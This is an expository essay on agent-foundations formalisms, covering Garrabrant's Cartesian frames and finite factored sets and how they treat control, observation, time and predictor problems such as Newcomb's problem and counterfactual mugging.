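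In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The agent cannot see inside the closed box. Garrabrant and colleagues use the contents of the box as the columns:

| | Box full | Box empty |
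|---|---|---|
| take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes gives $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates taking one. One can also use the accuracy of the prediction as the columns:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither option dominates. Both tables contain the same four results and differ only in the order of the results in the second row. The agent has the same options in both, and it cannot ensure in either table that the closed box is full, because each row contains one result where it is full and one where it is empty.

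With Savage's formula, the recommendation depends on which table is used. If the prediction is right with probability 0.9 whichever option the agent takes, the second table gives an expected $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. But in the first table, the expected payoff is $1,000 higher for taking both, whatever fixed probability "box full" has. Jeffrey's formula lets the probability of a full box depend on the choice, from 0.9 if the agent takes one box to 0.1 if it takes both, and gives $900,000 and $101,000 in both tables.

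Causal decision theorists reject this calculation. As Joyce explains, they object that Jeffrey's original theory can favour an act that is a sign of a good result but does not cause it. They would prefer the first table, because the choice cannot affect what is already in the box. In the second table, if the agent switches from one box to two and the prediction stays right, the box also changes from full to empty.

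The definition of a Cartesian frame allows both tables. Each column specifies what would happen under each option, so choosing the columns means taking a position on what would have happened had the agent chosen differently. The two sides disagree about this, and the formalism does not settle it. Transparent Newcomb, in which the agent sees the contents of the boxes before choosing, makes it even harder to treat the agent as choosing freely among rows.

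### What is lost when a game becomes a table

Savage treats a sequence of decisions as one decision about a policy. If the cook might spoil the omelette and then have to find another breakfast, he replaces "break into the bowl" with several acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it turns out to be rotten. Game theorists do the same when they turn a game with successive moves into a table of policies. For the ultimatum game, with the proposer's payoff first, the table is:

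| Responder's policy | Offer of 6 | Offer of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| accept any offer | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| accept only the 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| accept only the 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| reject any offer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the responder adopts the second policy and the proposer offers 6. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, since the responder would reject an offer of 3 and leave the proposer with nothing. But this outcome depends on a threat that the responder would have a reason to abandon, because once the proposer had offered 3, the responder would have to choose between 3 and nothing. The table shows that accepting any offer never gives the responder less, but it does not show when in the game the responder would have to carry out the threat.

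As the earlier version of this game showed, a frame can still reveal that the responder knew the offer when choosing, provided each world records the offer and the reply. If the worlds record only the payoffs, this information is lost too. Only three worlds remain, (6, 6), (9, 3) and (0, 0), and (0, 0) appears in both columns. An observable property must contain all of a column or none of it, so a property that contains (0, 0) must contain all three worlds, and one that doesn't must contain none. The responder therefore cannot observe the offer in this frame, even though in the game they hear it before they reply.

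## What does a Cartesian frame still take for granted?

Before anyone can derive anything from a Cartesian frame, they have to specify what counts as the agent, the options it is free to take, a set of possible worlds, and a function that assigns a world to each pair of agent and environment options.

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant lists the frame as the base from which he derives control, observation, subagents and time. He concedes that a frame shares the "basic conceit" of models like Hutter's, which is that agent and environment are separate, but he treats the separation as something people impose on a world that already contains the agent. How much this improves on Hutter depends on what people must decide in order to impose the separation.

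### Choice in a deterministic world

In his *Alignment Newsletter* review of the posts, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah notes that frames take choice as fundamental. They therefore don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws, under which the complete state of the world at one time fixes everything that happens later.

Suppose that, by the laws of nature, the umbrella carrier takes the umbrella exactly when the morning is cloudy, and rain follows exactly when the morning is cloudy. Then only two of the four worlds can occur, *ur* and *ns*. If we keep only what the laws allow, the agent has a single row, (*ur*, *ns*), the policy of carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains. An agent with one row controls nothing, so this agent is as powerless as the bystander of *C*₄.

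To restore the other rows, we have to decide what would have happened if the agent had left the umbrella at home on a rainy day. The laws alone do not settle this. The agent would have left the umbrella if the morning had been clear, but then there would have been no rain. It would also have left it if its brain alone had been different, and then it would have got wet. The entry *nr* in *C*₁ assumes that only the agent was different, and whoever fills in the matrix has to make that assumption.

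Shah answers that a frame describes what agency looks like "from the inside". If we are already modelling part of the world as able to choose, a frame is a suitable way to understand that part's perspective. This defence is reasonable because someone deliberating about an umbrella has to consider both taking it and leaving it, even if physics has settled which they will do. An agent that is certain of its own action cannot calculate the value of the alternative, as the five-and-ten problem shows.

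In a more ambitious answer, Garrabrant imagines the real world as "an enormous static object". If we look at one part of it at a certain level of detail, we may be able to compute one variable from another whatever the rest of the world is like. He wants to treat an agent's choices as a special case of such local functions, and he expects that where we find them may depend on how we group and divide things. On this view, "if I leave the umbrella, I will get wet" describes a pattern in the world and does not require anyone to break the world's laws.

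A Cartesian frame takes its function as given, and its definition provides no method for finding one in a static object. It also leaves out how the agent chooses. Garrabrant says that *A* can represent the agent before it chooses and that a single row *a* can represent the agent afterwards, but in an embedded agent, some physical process in the same world has to make that choice.

### The atmosphere as an agent

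The definition doesn't restrict what the rows describe. Shah illustrates the rules by treating the atmosphere as an agent that "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while its environment "chooses" whether the ice sheets melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if exactly one does, and cool if neither does.

| | Ice melts | Ice stays |
|---|---|---|
| trap sunlight | hot | neutral |
| let sunlight escape | neutral | cool |

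The atmosphere can ensure a neutral or warmer world by trapping sunlight, and it can prevent a hot world by letting sunlight escape. Like the agent threatened by a meteor, it controls nothing, because its rows have a world in common, which here is the neutral one.

Shah says nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent, and that he chose an unnatural example so readers would think about the underlying rule. But the rule gives no reason to exclude the atmosphere. Suppose we use more detailed worlds that record separately whether the atmosphere trapped sunlight and whether the ice melted. All four cells are then different, and the matrix is *C*₁ with trapping sunlight in place of carrying an umbrella and melting ice in place of rain. The atmosphere controls whether it traps sunlight in exactly the sense that a person controls whether they have an umbrella. Because the two matrices differ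 only in their labels, no test that uses the matrix alone could accept the person as an agent and reject the atmosphere.

Requiring an agent to observe something would not help. One could write *C*₂ for a stone on a muddy slope, with rows for rolling always, never, only in the rain and only in the sun, and the stone would then count as observing the weather. We cannot dismiss these options just because the slope and the mud determine what the stone does, since in a deterministic world a person's brain and surroundings determine what the person does too. We would need a rule that separates real options from invented ones, and the definition of a frame does not include one. Shah therefore warns readers not to expect a result that tells them how to find agents in a neural network.

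Garrabrant does not want his definitions to depend on such a rule. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, host Daniel Filan asked about an oddity in the newer theory, whose definition of a subagent still holds if one swaps the subagent with the rest of the world. Filan wondered whether restricting what counts as an agent would remove this symmetry. Garrabrant agreed that one could add a restriction, but said he had no good reason to, because part of his aim is "to not have to make that choice of what counts as an agent". He finds it useful that his definitions also apply to things we would not want to call agents.

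This generality is useful. As Shah points out, we can treat a sports team as the agent, with the field and the other team as its environment, or treat one player as the agent and include the teammates in the environment. The definitions of control and observation apply in both cases, so we don't first have to decide whether a team is really an agent.

Garrabrant's answer is a good reply to anyone who reads the definition of a frame as a failed test for agency, since he never proposed it as one. But I don't think it resolves the objection, because some of his own purposes require a test for agency.

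In the same interview he discusses building an AI system that optimizes locally and does not look far ahead, which is called "myopia". To check whether a system is myopic, we would have to work out what it is optimizing for by looking at it, which he says we generally cannot do. If a theory fits a person and the atmosphere equally well, we cannot use it to decide where to look.

He also told AXRP that factored sets had left him more confused about how to define agents. His usual definition had been that "agency is time travel", meaning that the future affects the past through an agent's modelling and optimization. For example, someone drives to the store because of the meal they are going to eat. He had what he called a vague hope of identifying agents by finding where this internal order of events differs from the physical order. Definitions based on causal graphs test for agency in a different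 way.

### Where the worlds come from

A commenter on Garrabrant's original post raised a problem with the set *W*. If every pair of options led to a different world, the matrix would only record which row and column had occurred, so the interesting frames are those in which some worlds repeat. But the commenter argued that under the laws of physics, at the smallest scale, two different states never become the same state, so *W* must be an abstract model rather than the physical world in full detail. If someone has designed that model to suit one particular agent, it is unclear why anyone would put several different frames on it.

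This seriously affects the definition of observation. In *C*₂, an agent following *u* and an agent following *u*↔*r* both carry an umbrella in the rain, and both cells contain *ur*. If the laws are deterministic, the two agents must differ physically, or they would also do the same thing in the sun. A complete description of the world would record that difference, so the two cells would contain different worlds. The same is true of the other repeated worlds, so the eight cells would contain eight different worlds.

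To observe rain, the agent now needs a row that matches *u* when it rains and *n* when the sun shines. Each world appears in only one row, so this row would have to be both *u* and *n*, which is impossible. The agent can still control whether it has an umbrella, because *u* guarantees one and *n* rules one out. But it can no longer observe anything except what is certain or impossible, however well it can see the sky. If a world is a whole history, the same is true even without reversible laws, because the history includes the agent's state in the morning.

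Garrabrant and colleagues treat possible worlds as relative to a level of description and do not claim that *W* contains every detail. The umbrella example, for instance, ignores the umbrella's colour. Different agents' frames can also share the same *W*. In the ultimatum game, the proposer's frame and the responder's frame use the same worlds, which record the offer and the reply.

That answers the commenter's question about using several frames, but the modeller still has to choose which facts about the agent to leave out before the matrix can show what the agent observes. The worlds of *C*₂ have to include whether the agent carries an umbrella and omit the policy that led it to do so. This assumes less than Pearl's list of variables does, because it does not specify how to divide *W*.

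### The function and the product

Garrabrant told AXRP that when he finished the work on Cartesian frames, he was dissatisfied with the function from *A* × *E* to *W*, where *A* × *E* is the set of all pairs of an agent option and an environment option. He felt that this function "was itself derived, but not treated that way".

He knew how to break down part of it, because a function is a relation that meets an extra condition. We can write *C*₁ as a list of four entries: (*u*, *r*) goes with *ur*, (*u*, *s*) with *us*, (*n*, *r*) with *nr*, and (*n*, *s*) with *ns*. A relation can be any such list, including one that gives two worlds for the same pair, or none. It is a function if it gives exactly one world for each pair. So we can start with a relation and ask whether the two choices together determine the world, instead of assuming that they do.

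Garrabrant wanted a similar account of the product *A* × *E*. Treating the pairs as a product lets us change the agent's option while keeping the environment's fixed, and vice versa. He describes this as a system of interventions. For example, to ask what would have happened in *C*₁ without the umbrella, we stay in the rain column and move to the other row. He later writes in *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) that dividing the world into agent and environment in this way "gives us all our counterfactuals".

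In the umbrella example, the four worlds already form a product. The questions "Is there an umbrella?" and "What is the weather?" have two answers each, and every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. But suppose that nobody goes without an umbrella in the rain, so that *nr* is impossible and three worlds remain. Having no umbrella now rules out rain, so the two questions can no longer be answered independently. No other pair of questions would work either, because the numbers of answers would have to multiply to three, which is prime, and each question needs at least two answers.

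A frame over three worlds can still have two rows and two columns, as the atmosphere's does, because one world can fill two cells. The independence of agent and environment then comes from the rows and columns that the modeller supplies, and *W* itself need not have it. The modeller also assumes free choice here, since a frame must pair every option of the agent with every option of the environment.

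Sometimes physical objects suggest how to divide the agent from its environment. For an organism, we can list the atoms inside it and the atoms outside. *Boundaries vs Frames* argues that we have no such list for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, or even for an organism whose environment is predicting it. Even where the world seems already divided into objects, that division could be wrong.

In late 2020, Garrabrant therefore set out to find the conditions that make a set of possibilities a product. This led him to orthogonality, a counterpart of independence defined without probabilities, and then to finite factored sets. A factored set is a set of worlds with chosen partitions whose values combine freely, and the agent's choice can be one of many partitions. He largely hoped to find "the one true underlying factorization" of the world, but by 2022 he thought it would not be so simple, because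 we might need to reason with several frames that don't share a single underlying factorization.

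## How do factored sets derive time from choices?

A finite factored set consists of a finite set *S* and some basic questions about its elements, called factors, whose answers can combine in any way. It has no clock or list of moments. Instead, one question comes before another if every factor needed to answer the first is also needed to answer the second. Making an agent's choice a factor therefore puts that choice at the start of the order.

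*Saving Time* (2021), a MIRI post in which Garrabrant announced the theory, explains why he wanted such an order. His shortest description of time is that it is causality, and he hoped to save it from the causal loops that arise in decision theory.

### Factorizations

A factorization of *S* is a set *B* of partitions of *S*, each with at least two parts, such that for any choice of one part from each partition, exactly one element of *S* lies in all the chosen parts. The partitions in *B* are called factors, and the pair *F* = (*S*, *B*) is a factored set. Whereas a partition divides *S* into separate pieces, a factorization expresses *S* as a product, so the number of elements in *S* is the product of the numbers of parts in the factors.

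The four umbrella worlds have four factorizations. One has a single factor, the question "Which of the four worlds is it?". Each of the other three uses two of the questions "Is there an umbrella?", "What is the weather?" and "Does the umbrella's presence or absence suit the weather?". Any two of these questions have four combinations of answers, and each combination picks out one world.

A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, a set of eight has 1,681, and a set of twelve has more than 13 million. Garrabrant was surprised to find the sequence of these counts missing from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where mathematicians check whether a sequence has been studied before. He added it in April 2021.

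### History, orthogonality and "before"

The history of a partition *X*, written *h*(*X*), is the smallest set of factors whose values fix the value of *X*. A factor belongs to the history exactly when changing that factor alone can change the value of *X* for at least one element. Three definitions follow from this one:

- *X* and *Y* are orthogonal if *h*(*X*) and *h*(*Y*) have no factor in common.
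- *X* is before *Y* if *h*(*X*) is contained in *h*(*Y*).
- *X* is strictly before *Y* if *h*(*X*) is contained in *h*(*Y*) and the two histories differ.

The talk *Finite Factored Sets* compares a history to the past light cone of an event in physics, the region of space and time from which something could have influenced the event. If one event can influence another, the first event's past light cone lies inside the second's.

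Suppose we take the umbrella and the weather as the factors of the four worlds. The history of "Does the umbrella suit the weather?" then contains both factors, so the umbrella and the weather are each strictly before it. The question is not orthogonal to the weather, even though every combination of answer and weather is possible, because changing only the weather changes the answer. But if we take the weather and "Does the umbrella suit the weather?" as the factors, the umbrella comes last. The order therefore depends on which factors we choose, even though the worlds are the same.

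The history of a factor contains only the factor itself. Anything strictly before it would have a smaller history, which could only be the empty set. The only partition with an empty history is the trivial one, which has a single part and so has the same value everywhere, so nothing informative can come strictly before a factor. In his interview with AXRP, Garrabrant compared factors to prime numbers, which are left after dividing a number as far as possible. If a choice is a factor, nothing else in the model helps determine it, and this is how the theory expresses the idea that the choice is free.

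One can also define the order of time using only orthogonality, without mentioning histories. Garrabrant proves that *X* is before *Y* exactly when every partition orthogonal to *Y* is also orthogonal to *X*.

These definitions need a finite set of factors, because with infinitely many factors there may be no smallest set that fixes a partition. For example, there could be an endless series of days, each rainy or sunny, with one factor for each day. To find out whether it rains on only finitely many days, we can ignore the first day, or the first million. We don't need any particular day, but we do have to look at some days, so no smallest set of days answers the question.

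### The umbrella in eight elements

The four worlds record what the agent does but not what it would have done in other weather. To include this, we can use three factors with two values each: the weather *R*, what the agent would do in rain *A*ᵣ, and what it would do in sun *A*ₛ. They have eight combinations, which are the elements of *S*:

| Element | *R* | *A*ᵣ: in rain | *A*ₛ: in sun | Policy *A* | Act *U* | World |
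|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | carry | carry | *u* | carry | *ur* |
| 2 | rain | carry | leave | *u*↔*r* | carry | *ur* |
| 3 | rain | leave | carry | *u*↔*s* | leave | *nr* |
| 4 | rain | leave | leave | *n* | leave | *nr* |
| 5 | sun | carry | carry | *u* | carry | *us* |
| 6 | sun | carry | leave | *u*↔*r* | leave | *ns* |
| 7 | sun | leave | carry | *u*↔*s* | carry | *us* |
| 8 | sun | leave | leave | *n* | leave | *ns* |

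The policy *A* combines *A*ᵣ and *A*ₛ. Its four parts are {1, 5}, {2, 6}, {3, 7} and {4, 8}. The history of the policy is {*A*ᵣ, *A*ₛ}, and the history of the weather is {*R*}. These histories share no factor, so the policy is orthogonal to the weather.

The act *U*, which is whether the agent actually carries the umbrella, has the parts {1, 2, 5, 7} and {3, 4, 6, 8}. Elements 2 and 6 differ only in the weather *R*, elements 1 and 3 only in *A*ᵣ, and elements 5 and 6 only in *A*ₛ. In each pair, the agent carries the umbrella in the first element but not in the second, so the history of *U* is {*R*, *A*ᵣ, *A*ₛ}.

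The histories of the weather and the policy are each a proper subset of the history of the act, so the weather and the policy are both strictly before the act. This matches the ordinary description, in which the agent has a policy, sees the weather and then takes the umbrella or leaves it. But the model contains no times, only a rule that computes the act from the weather and the policy.

The history of the act includes *A*ₛ, even though *A*ₛ does not affect the act when it rains. A history has to include every factor that could matter, so we cannot leave out *A*ₛ after learning that it is raining.

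For an agent that can respond to the weather, the free choice is therefore the policy. The act cannot be a factor alongside the weather, because it depends on the weather. The agent of *C*₁ chooses without knowing the weather, so we can factor the set of four worlds into the umbrella and the weather. The act is then a factor itself and is orthogonal to the weather.

This model also avoids a problem with Cartesian frames, in which the umbrella carrier can no longer observe the weather once the worlds record its policy. Here the weather still comes strictly before the act, even though the model's eight elements record the policy.

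### From factors back to frames

Garrabrant defines a model of a set *W* as a finite factored set together with a function that assigns a member of *W* to each of its elements. Several elements can be assigned the same world, so the model can contain facts that the worlds leave out. The last column of the table is such a function. It assigns *ur* to elements 1 and 2, *nr* to 3 and 4, *us* to 5 and 7, and *ns* to 6 and 8.

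Now merge *A*ᵣ and *A*ₛ into a single factor *A* with four values, and keep *R* as the other factor. If we use the values of *A* as rows and the values of *R* as columns, each cell contains one element, together with its world:

| | *r* | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | 1: *ur* | 5: *us* |
| *n* | 4: *nr* | 8: *ns* |
| *u*↔*r* | 2: *ur* | 6: *ns* |
| *u*↔*s* | 3: *nr* | 7: *us* |

This is *C*₂. According to Garrabrant, a model of *W* with two factors is "in effect a Cartesian frame over *W*", except that it does not record which factor is the agent. *C*₂ and its dual, in which the weather is the agent, therefore have the same factored set. The bystander's frame *C*₄ does not correspond to a two-factor model, because it has only one row and a factor needs at least two parts.

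We can also divide the three factors between agent and environment differently. We could treat *A*ᵣ alone as the agent, so that the environment settles both the weather and what happens to the umbrella in the sun. This agent makes only one part of the original agent's choice. Garrabrant represents one kind of subagent this way, with one factor for the subagent and a pair of factors for the larger agent.

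There are three ways to divide three factors into two groups, and either group can be the agent, so the model contains six frames. The modeller still has to supply the factors but no longer has to decide in advance which belong to the agent. But merging factors changes the order in time. *A*ᵣ and *A*ₛ are strictly before the policy in the three-factor model, while nothing informative is strictly before it in the two-factor model.

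### Time within Cartesian frames

Cartesian frames could already represent the passage of time, mainly through an operation called externalizing, which moves some of the agent's choices into the environment.

In a Cartesian frame for chess, each world is the full record of a game, each row is a complete strategy for White, and each column is a complete strategy for Black. Before the game, White controls its own first move. White cannot observe Black's reply, because the environment alone must determine anything an agent observes, and the reply can depend on White's first move.

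To represent White after the first move, we group White's strategies by their first move. The new environment specifies one of these groups and a strategy for Black. The new agent picks one strategy from each group, so each of its options is a complete plan for how to continue after every possible first move. White can no longer control the first move but can now observe it, because White can follow one plan if the first move was with the king's pawn and another if it was not. White can also observe Black's reply, because it is determined by the first move and Black's strategy, which are both in the environment.

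If we repeat this for the first two moves, the first three and so on, we get a sequence of frames, one for White at each stage of the game. *Time in Cartesian Frames* proves that in such a sequence the agent can control less and less and observe more and more. This matches the familiar way people lose opportunities and gain knowledge as time passes.

However, we have to supply the stages ourselves. In the chess example, we partition the set of games by the first move, then by the first two moves, and so on, with each partition finer than the last. We put in the order of the moves by choosing these partitions, and the frames then show what White can do at each stage. This helps explain why Garrabrant concluded that Cartesian frames mostly failed to capture time. In the umbrella model, by contrast, we don't have to specify that the weather comes before the act, because this follows from the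 factors and the rule for the act.

### Conditional orthogonality and evidence about time

Two partitions that are not orthogonal can become orthogonal given a third. For example, suppose the agent tosses a coin on cloudy mornings to decide whether to take the umbrella, and never takes it on clear ones. Three factors are enough to model this: whether the morning is cloudy, whether a cloudy morning would bring rain, and how the coin lands. The histories of rain and the umbrella both include the first factor, so the two are not orthogonal. On cloudy mornings, though, rain depends only on the second factor and the umbrella only on the coin. On clear mornings there is neither rain nor an umbrella, so both histories are empty. Rain and the umbrella are therefore orthogonal given whether the morning is cloudy.

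To define this exactly, we need the history of a partition *X* within a subset *E* of *S*. It is the smallest set *C* of factors that meets two conditions:

- Among the elements of *E*, the values of the factors in *C* fix the value of *X*.
- If we take the values of the factors in *C* from one element of *E* and the values of the other factors from another, the result is always in *E*.

*X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *E* if their histories within *E* share no factor. They are orthogonal given a partition *Z* if they are orthogonal given each part of *Z*.

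The second condition matters when learning something connects variables that were orthogonal. In the eight-element model, the weather and the policy are orthogonal. Suppose we learn that the agent is carrying the umbrella, which leaves elements 1, 2, 5 and 7. If we combine the rain of element 2 with the policy of element 7, we get element 3, which is excluded because the agent leaves the umbrella behind. The weather alone therefore violates the condition, and its history grows to include all three factors. The policy's history grows in the same way, so the two are no longer orthogonal. This makes sense, because if we see the agent with an umbrella and then learn that the sun is shining, we can rule out the policy of carrying it only in the rain.

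None of these definitions uses probabilities, but Garrabrant proves an exact connection with them. A probability distribution respects the factors if the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of its factor values, which means that the factors are independent. He calls his main result the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. It states that *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* exactly when they are conditionally independent given *Z* in every distribution that respects the factors. In symbols, for all parts *x*, *y* and *z* of these partitions and every such distribution *P*,

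*P*(*x* ∩ *z*) × *P*(*y* ∩ *z*) = *P*(*x* ∩ *y* ∩ *z*) × *P*(*z*).

This gives a way to infer time from data without knowing the factors. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the agent follows a forecast, so its umbrella choice suits the weather on 90% of rainy days and 90% of sunny days. An observer records only which of the four worlds occurs each day. The weather and the umbrella are correlated, but Pearl's method cannot determine the direction of the arrow between them from these two variables alone. However, the observer can also work out from the same records whether the umbrella choice suits the weather, and this third variable is independent of the weather.

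Let *V* be the partition that this question defines, and assume that the independence reflects orthogonality. *U* and *V* together determine *R*, so every factor in the history of *R* belongs to the history of *U* or of *V*. The histories of *R* and *V* share no factors, so the history of *R* lies inside the history of *U*. By the same argument, so does the history of *V*. Because *V* is not certain, its history contains at least one factor, which belongs to the history of *U* but not to that of *R*. The weather is therefore strictly before the umbrella in every factored set that fits the data.

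The argument depends on treating an observed independence as orthogonality, which the theorem does not guarantee for a single distribution. If it rained on exactly half of the days, *V* would also be independent of the umbrella. The same reasoning would then put the umbrella strictly before the weather as well, which is impossible.

Garrabrant told AXRP that both his method and Pearl's rule out such coincidences by assumption. He regards this as a limitation, because an agent with no reason to favour either of two outcomes will naturally give each a probability of one half. He suggested adding symmetries to factored sets to handle these cases but had not worked out whether inference would still be possible. He also said temporal inference makes most sense for trials one can repeat many times, which is rarely true of an agent's decisions.

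### Choices that have causes

Real choices have causes, but if nothing informative comes strictly before a factor, treating a person's choice as a factor seems to imply that their brain, upbringing and surroundings didn't influence it.

Part of the answer is that a factor is first only in a particular model. The umbrella model leaves out the agent's childhood, so it does not imply that the childhood had no effect on the policy. But we cannot always leave causes out, so making a choice a factor is a claim that can turn out to be false. On the cloudy mornings, the clouds affect both the umbrella and the rain. If we made the umbrella and the rain separate factors, they would have to be independent in every distribution that respects the factors, but in the data they are dependent.

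Garrabrant thinks of factors as independent sources of randomness. As he explained to AXRP, if *Y* depends partly on an earlier *X*, the factor is the extra randomness that goes into *Y* once *X* is known, not *Y* itself. On the cloudy mornings, this extra randomness comes from the coin.

An agent does not have to be a factor either. Garrabrant's definition of observation allows any partition to represent the agent, with its parts as the agent's options. The umbrella choice can therefore count as an agent even though the clouds are strictly before it. This answers the objection, but it gives up the idea that an agent's choice comes first. If the agent took the umbrella on every cloudy morning without tossing a coin, "Is it cloudy?" and "Is there an umbrella?" would be the same partition, and the agent would contribute nothing of its own.

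The talk *Finite Factored Sets* applies the theory to a deterministic world, the Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. The states of a cell and its eight neighbours determine whether that cell is alive at the next step. The factors are the cells' initial states. A cell's history contains nine of these factors after one step and 25 after two. When one cell's history lies inside another's, "before" agrees with the order of the steps. Two cells are orthogonal if they are far enough apart that their histories do not overlap.

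Unlike a Cartesian frame, a factored set can therefore describe deterministic laws directly, but an agent's decisions may then not count as free. If a pattern in the Game of Life were complex enough to make decisions, the history of each decision would be a set of cells on the starting board, possibly a very large one. Only the starting cells, which nobody would call choices, would be free in the sense of coming first.

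### When two orders of time disagree

The order of time can change when we learn something. Garrabrant defines conditional time in the same way as conditional orthogonality, so *X* is before *Y* given *E* if the history of *X* within *E* is contained in the history of *Y* within *E*. He thinks it is plausible that this has important philosophical meaning, but he is not sure. It could be useful, for example, where time seems to run in different directions at different levels of description.

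The umbrella model contains a reversal of this kind. Without any condition, the policy is strictly before the act. Given rain, the history of the act shrinks to {*A*ᵣ}, because only what the agent would do in rain matters. The history of the policy is still {*A*ᵣ, *A*ₛ}, so the act is now strictly before the policy.

On a rainy day, the policy determines whether the agent carries the umbrella, but that act reveals only half of the policy. The act is then a less detailed description of the policy. In a factored set, a less detailed description is never later than a more detailed one, so the act is no later than the policy.

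Such reversals are relevant to Garrabrant's hope of identifying agents by differences between their internal order of time and the physical order. For example, the driver goes to the store because of a meal that happens later. Garrabrant suggested on the AXRP podcast that conditioning a factored set could produce the different orders.

The umbrella model is a reason to doubt that disagreement is enough. Its agent does not predict or plan, and the reversal happens only because the weather selects one half of the policy. A stone on a muddy slope, with one factor for whether it would roll in rain and another for whether it would roll in sun, has the same structure. Given rain, its rolling is strictly before its "policy" too. To distinguish the driver from the stone, we would need to know which conditions matter and what kind of disagreement they must produce, and Garrabrant has not specified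 either.

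## What do the formalisms say about choices that others predict?

Before an agent acts, a predictor can react to what the agent would do. The agent's policy may then affect what the agent later sees, or matter in circumstances where the agent never acts. In such cases, an agent that takes what it sees as given can choose badly. Garrabrant's account of observation for embedded agents uses factored sets to define when an agent can safely take something as given.

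### Observation in a factored set

Let *S* be the set of elements of a factored set. A partition *A* of *S* represents the agent, and its parts are the agent's options. An event *E* is a subset of *S*, such as the elements in which it rains. A second partition, *W*, records everything the agent cares about. The agent observes *E* with respect to *W* if two conditions hold:

- *A* is orthogonal to the question of whether *E* holds.
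- *A* is orthogonal to *W* given that *E* does not hold.

In other words, the choice cannot affect whether *E* holds, and if *E* fails, the choice cannot affect anything the agent cares about. The agent can therefore choose as if *E* were true, even if it is false.

In the eight-element umbrella model, if the agent cares about which of the four worlds occurs, *W* has the parts {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 7} and {6, 8}. We can treat *A*ᵣ, what the agent would do in rain, as an agent in its own right. The history of *A*ᵣ contains only *A*ᵣ, and the history of the weather contains only *R*, so the first condition holds. If the sun shines, the world depends only on *A*ₛ, so the second condition also holds, and *A*ᵣ observes rain. By the same reasoning, *A*ₛ observes sun.

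The whole policy observes neither event, because it makes a difference in both kinds of weather. Garrabrant therefore extends the definition from events to partitions. An agent observes a partition if it is orthogonal to that partition and consists of one subagent for each possible answer, each observing its own answer. The umbrella carrier's policy consists of *A*ᵣ and *A*ₛ, so the agent observes the weather.

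The agent of *C*₁, which chooses without knowing the weather, does not observe the weather under the new definition. Its choice is a single factor that matters in both rain and sun, so we cannot split it into one subagent for rain and another for sun. The definition for Cartesian frames gives the same result here.

The two definitions disagree about *C*₂, where the agent can respond to the weather. In the two-factor model of this frame, the four policies are the values of a single factor *A*. The histories of *A*ᵣ and *A*ₛ are now both {*A*}, so what the agent would do in rain is no longer orthogonal to what happens in the sun, and the agent does not observe the weather under the factored-set definition. For example, a distribution that respects the two factors could give probability one half each to always and never carrying the umbrella, and what the agent would do in rain would then reveal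 what it would do in the sun. Observation in a factored set requires the agent's decisions for different circumstances to be separate, while a Cartesian frame only requires every combination of decisions to be available.

### Transparent Newcomb

In Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the large box contains $1,000,000 before deciding whether to also take the small box, which contains $1,000. Suppose the predictor is perfect and fills the large box exactly when the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Two factors are then enough to describe the problem: what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and what it would do on seeing it empty.

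| Element | On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Large box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take one | take one | full | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | take one | take both | full | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | take both | take one | empty | $0 |
| 4 | take both | take both | empty | $1,000 |

No element has a payoff of $1,001,000, because the predictor leaves the box empty for any agent that, on seeing it full, would reason that its contents are fixed and take both boxes.

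The first condition for observation fails here. The questions "Is the large box full?" and "What would the agent do on seeing it full?" both split the elements into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. They are the same partition, so the policy is not orthogonal to the contents of the box.

A Cartesian frame leads to the same conclusion. It has four rows and one column because the policy determines everything. The agent can ensure that the box is full and can also prevent this, so it controls the contents. The theorem that nothing is both controllable and observable then implies that the agent cannot observe the contents, even though it is looking at the box.

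The agent's decision about an empty box, by contrast, has no effect on whether the box is full, and no effect on the payoff if it is full. The part of the agent that makes this decision therefore observes that the box is empty, and can take both boxes for $1,000 without worrying about the predictor. This would change if the predictor filled the box only for agents that would take one box in either case, because the decision about an empty box would then also affect the contents.

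### Counterfactual mugging

The second condition fails in a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A perfectly reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails.

| Element | Coin | On tails, the agent would | Result |
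|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | pay | gains $10,000 |
| 2 | heads | refuse | nothing |
| 3 | tails | pay | loses $100 |
| 4 | tails | refuse | nothing |

The coin and the agent's decision are the two factors, so they are orthogonal and the first condition holds. But the decision makes a difference of $10,000 if the coin lands heads, so the agent does not observe tails and cannot safely choose as if only tails were possible.

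In the Cartesian frame, the agent has two rows. In one, it gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and in the other, it gets nothing on either. An agent that observed the coin would also have a row in which it gains $10,000 on heads and loses nothing on tails, but the predictor's rule makes this row impossible.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. Updateless decision theory recommends paying, because the decision affects what happens on heads as well as on tails. An updateless agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything. Before the toss, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth $0.

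Neither formalism has utilities, so neither includes this calculation. The failed condition shows that the agent cannot ignore heads, but not how much weight to give it.

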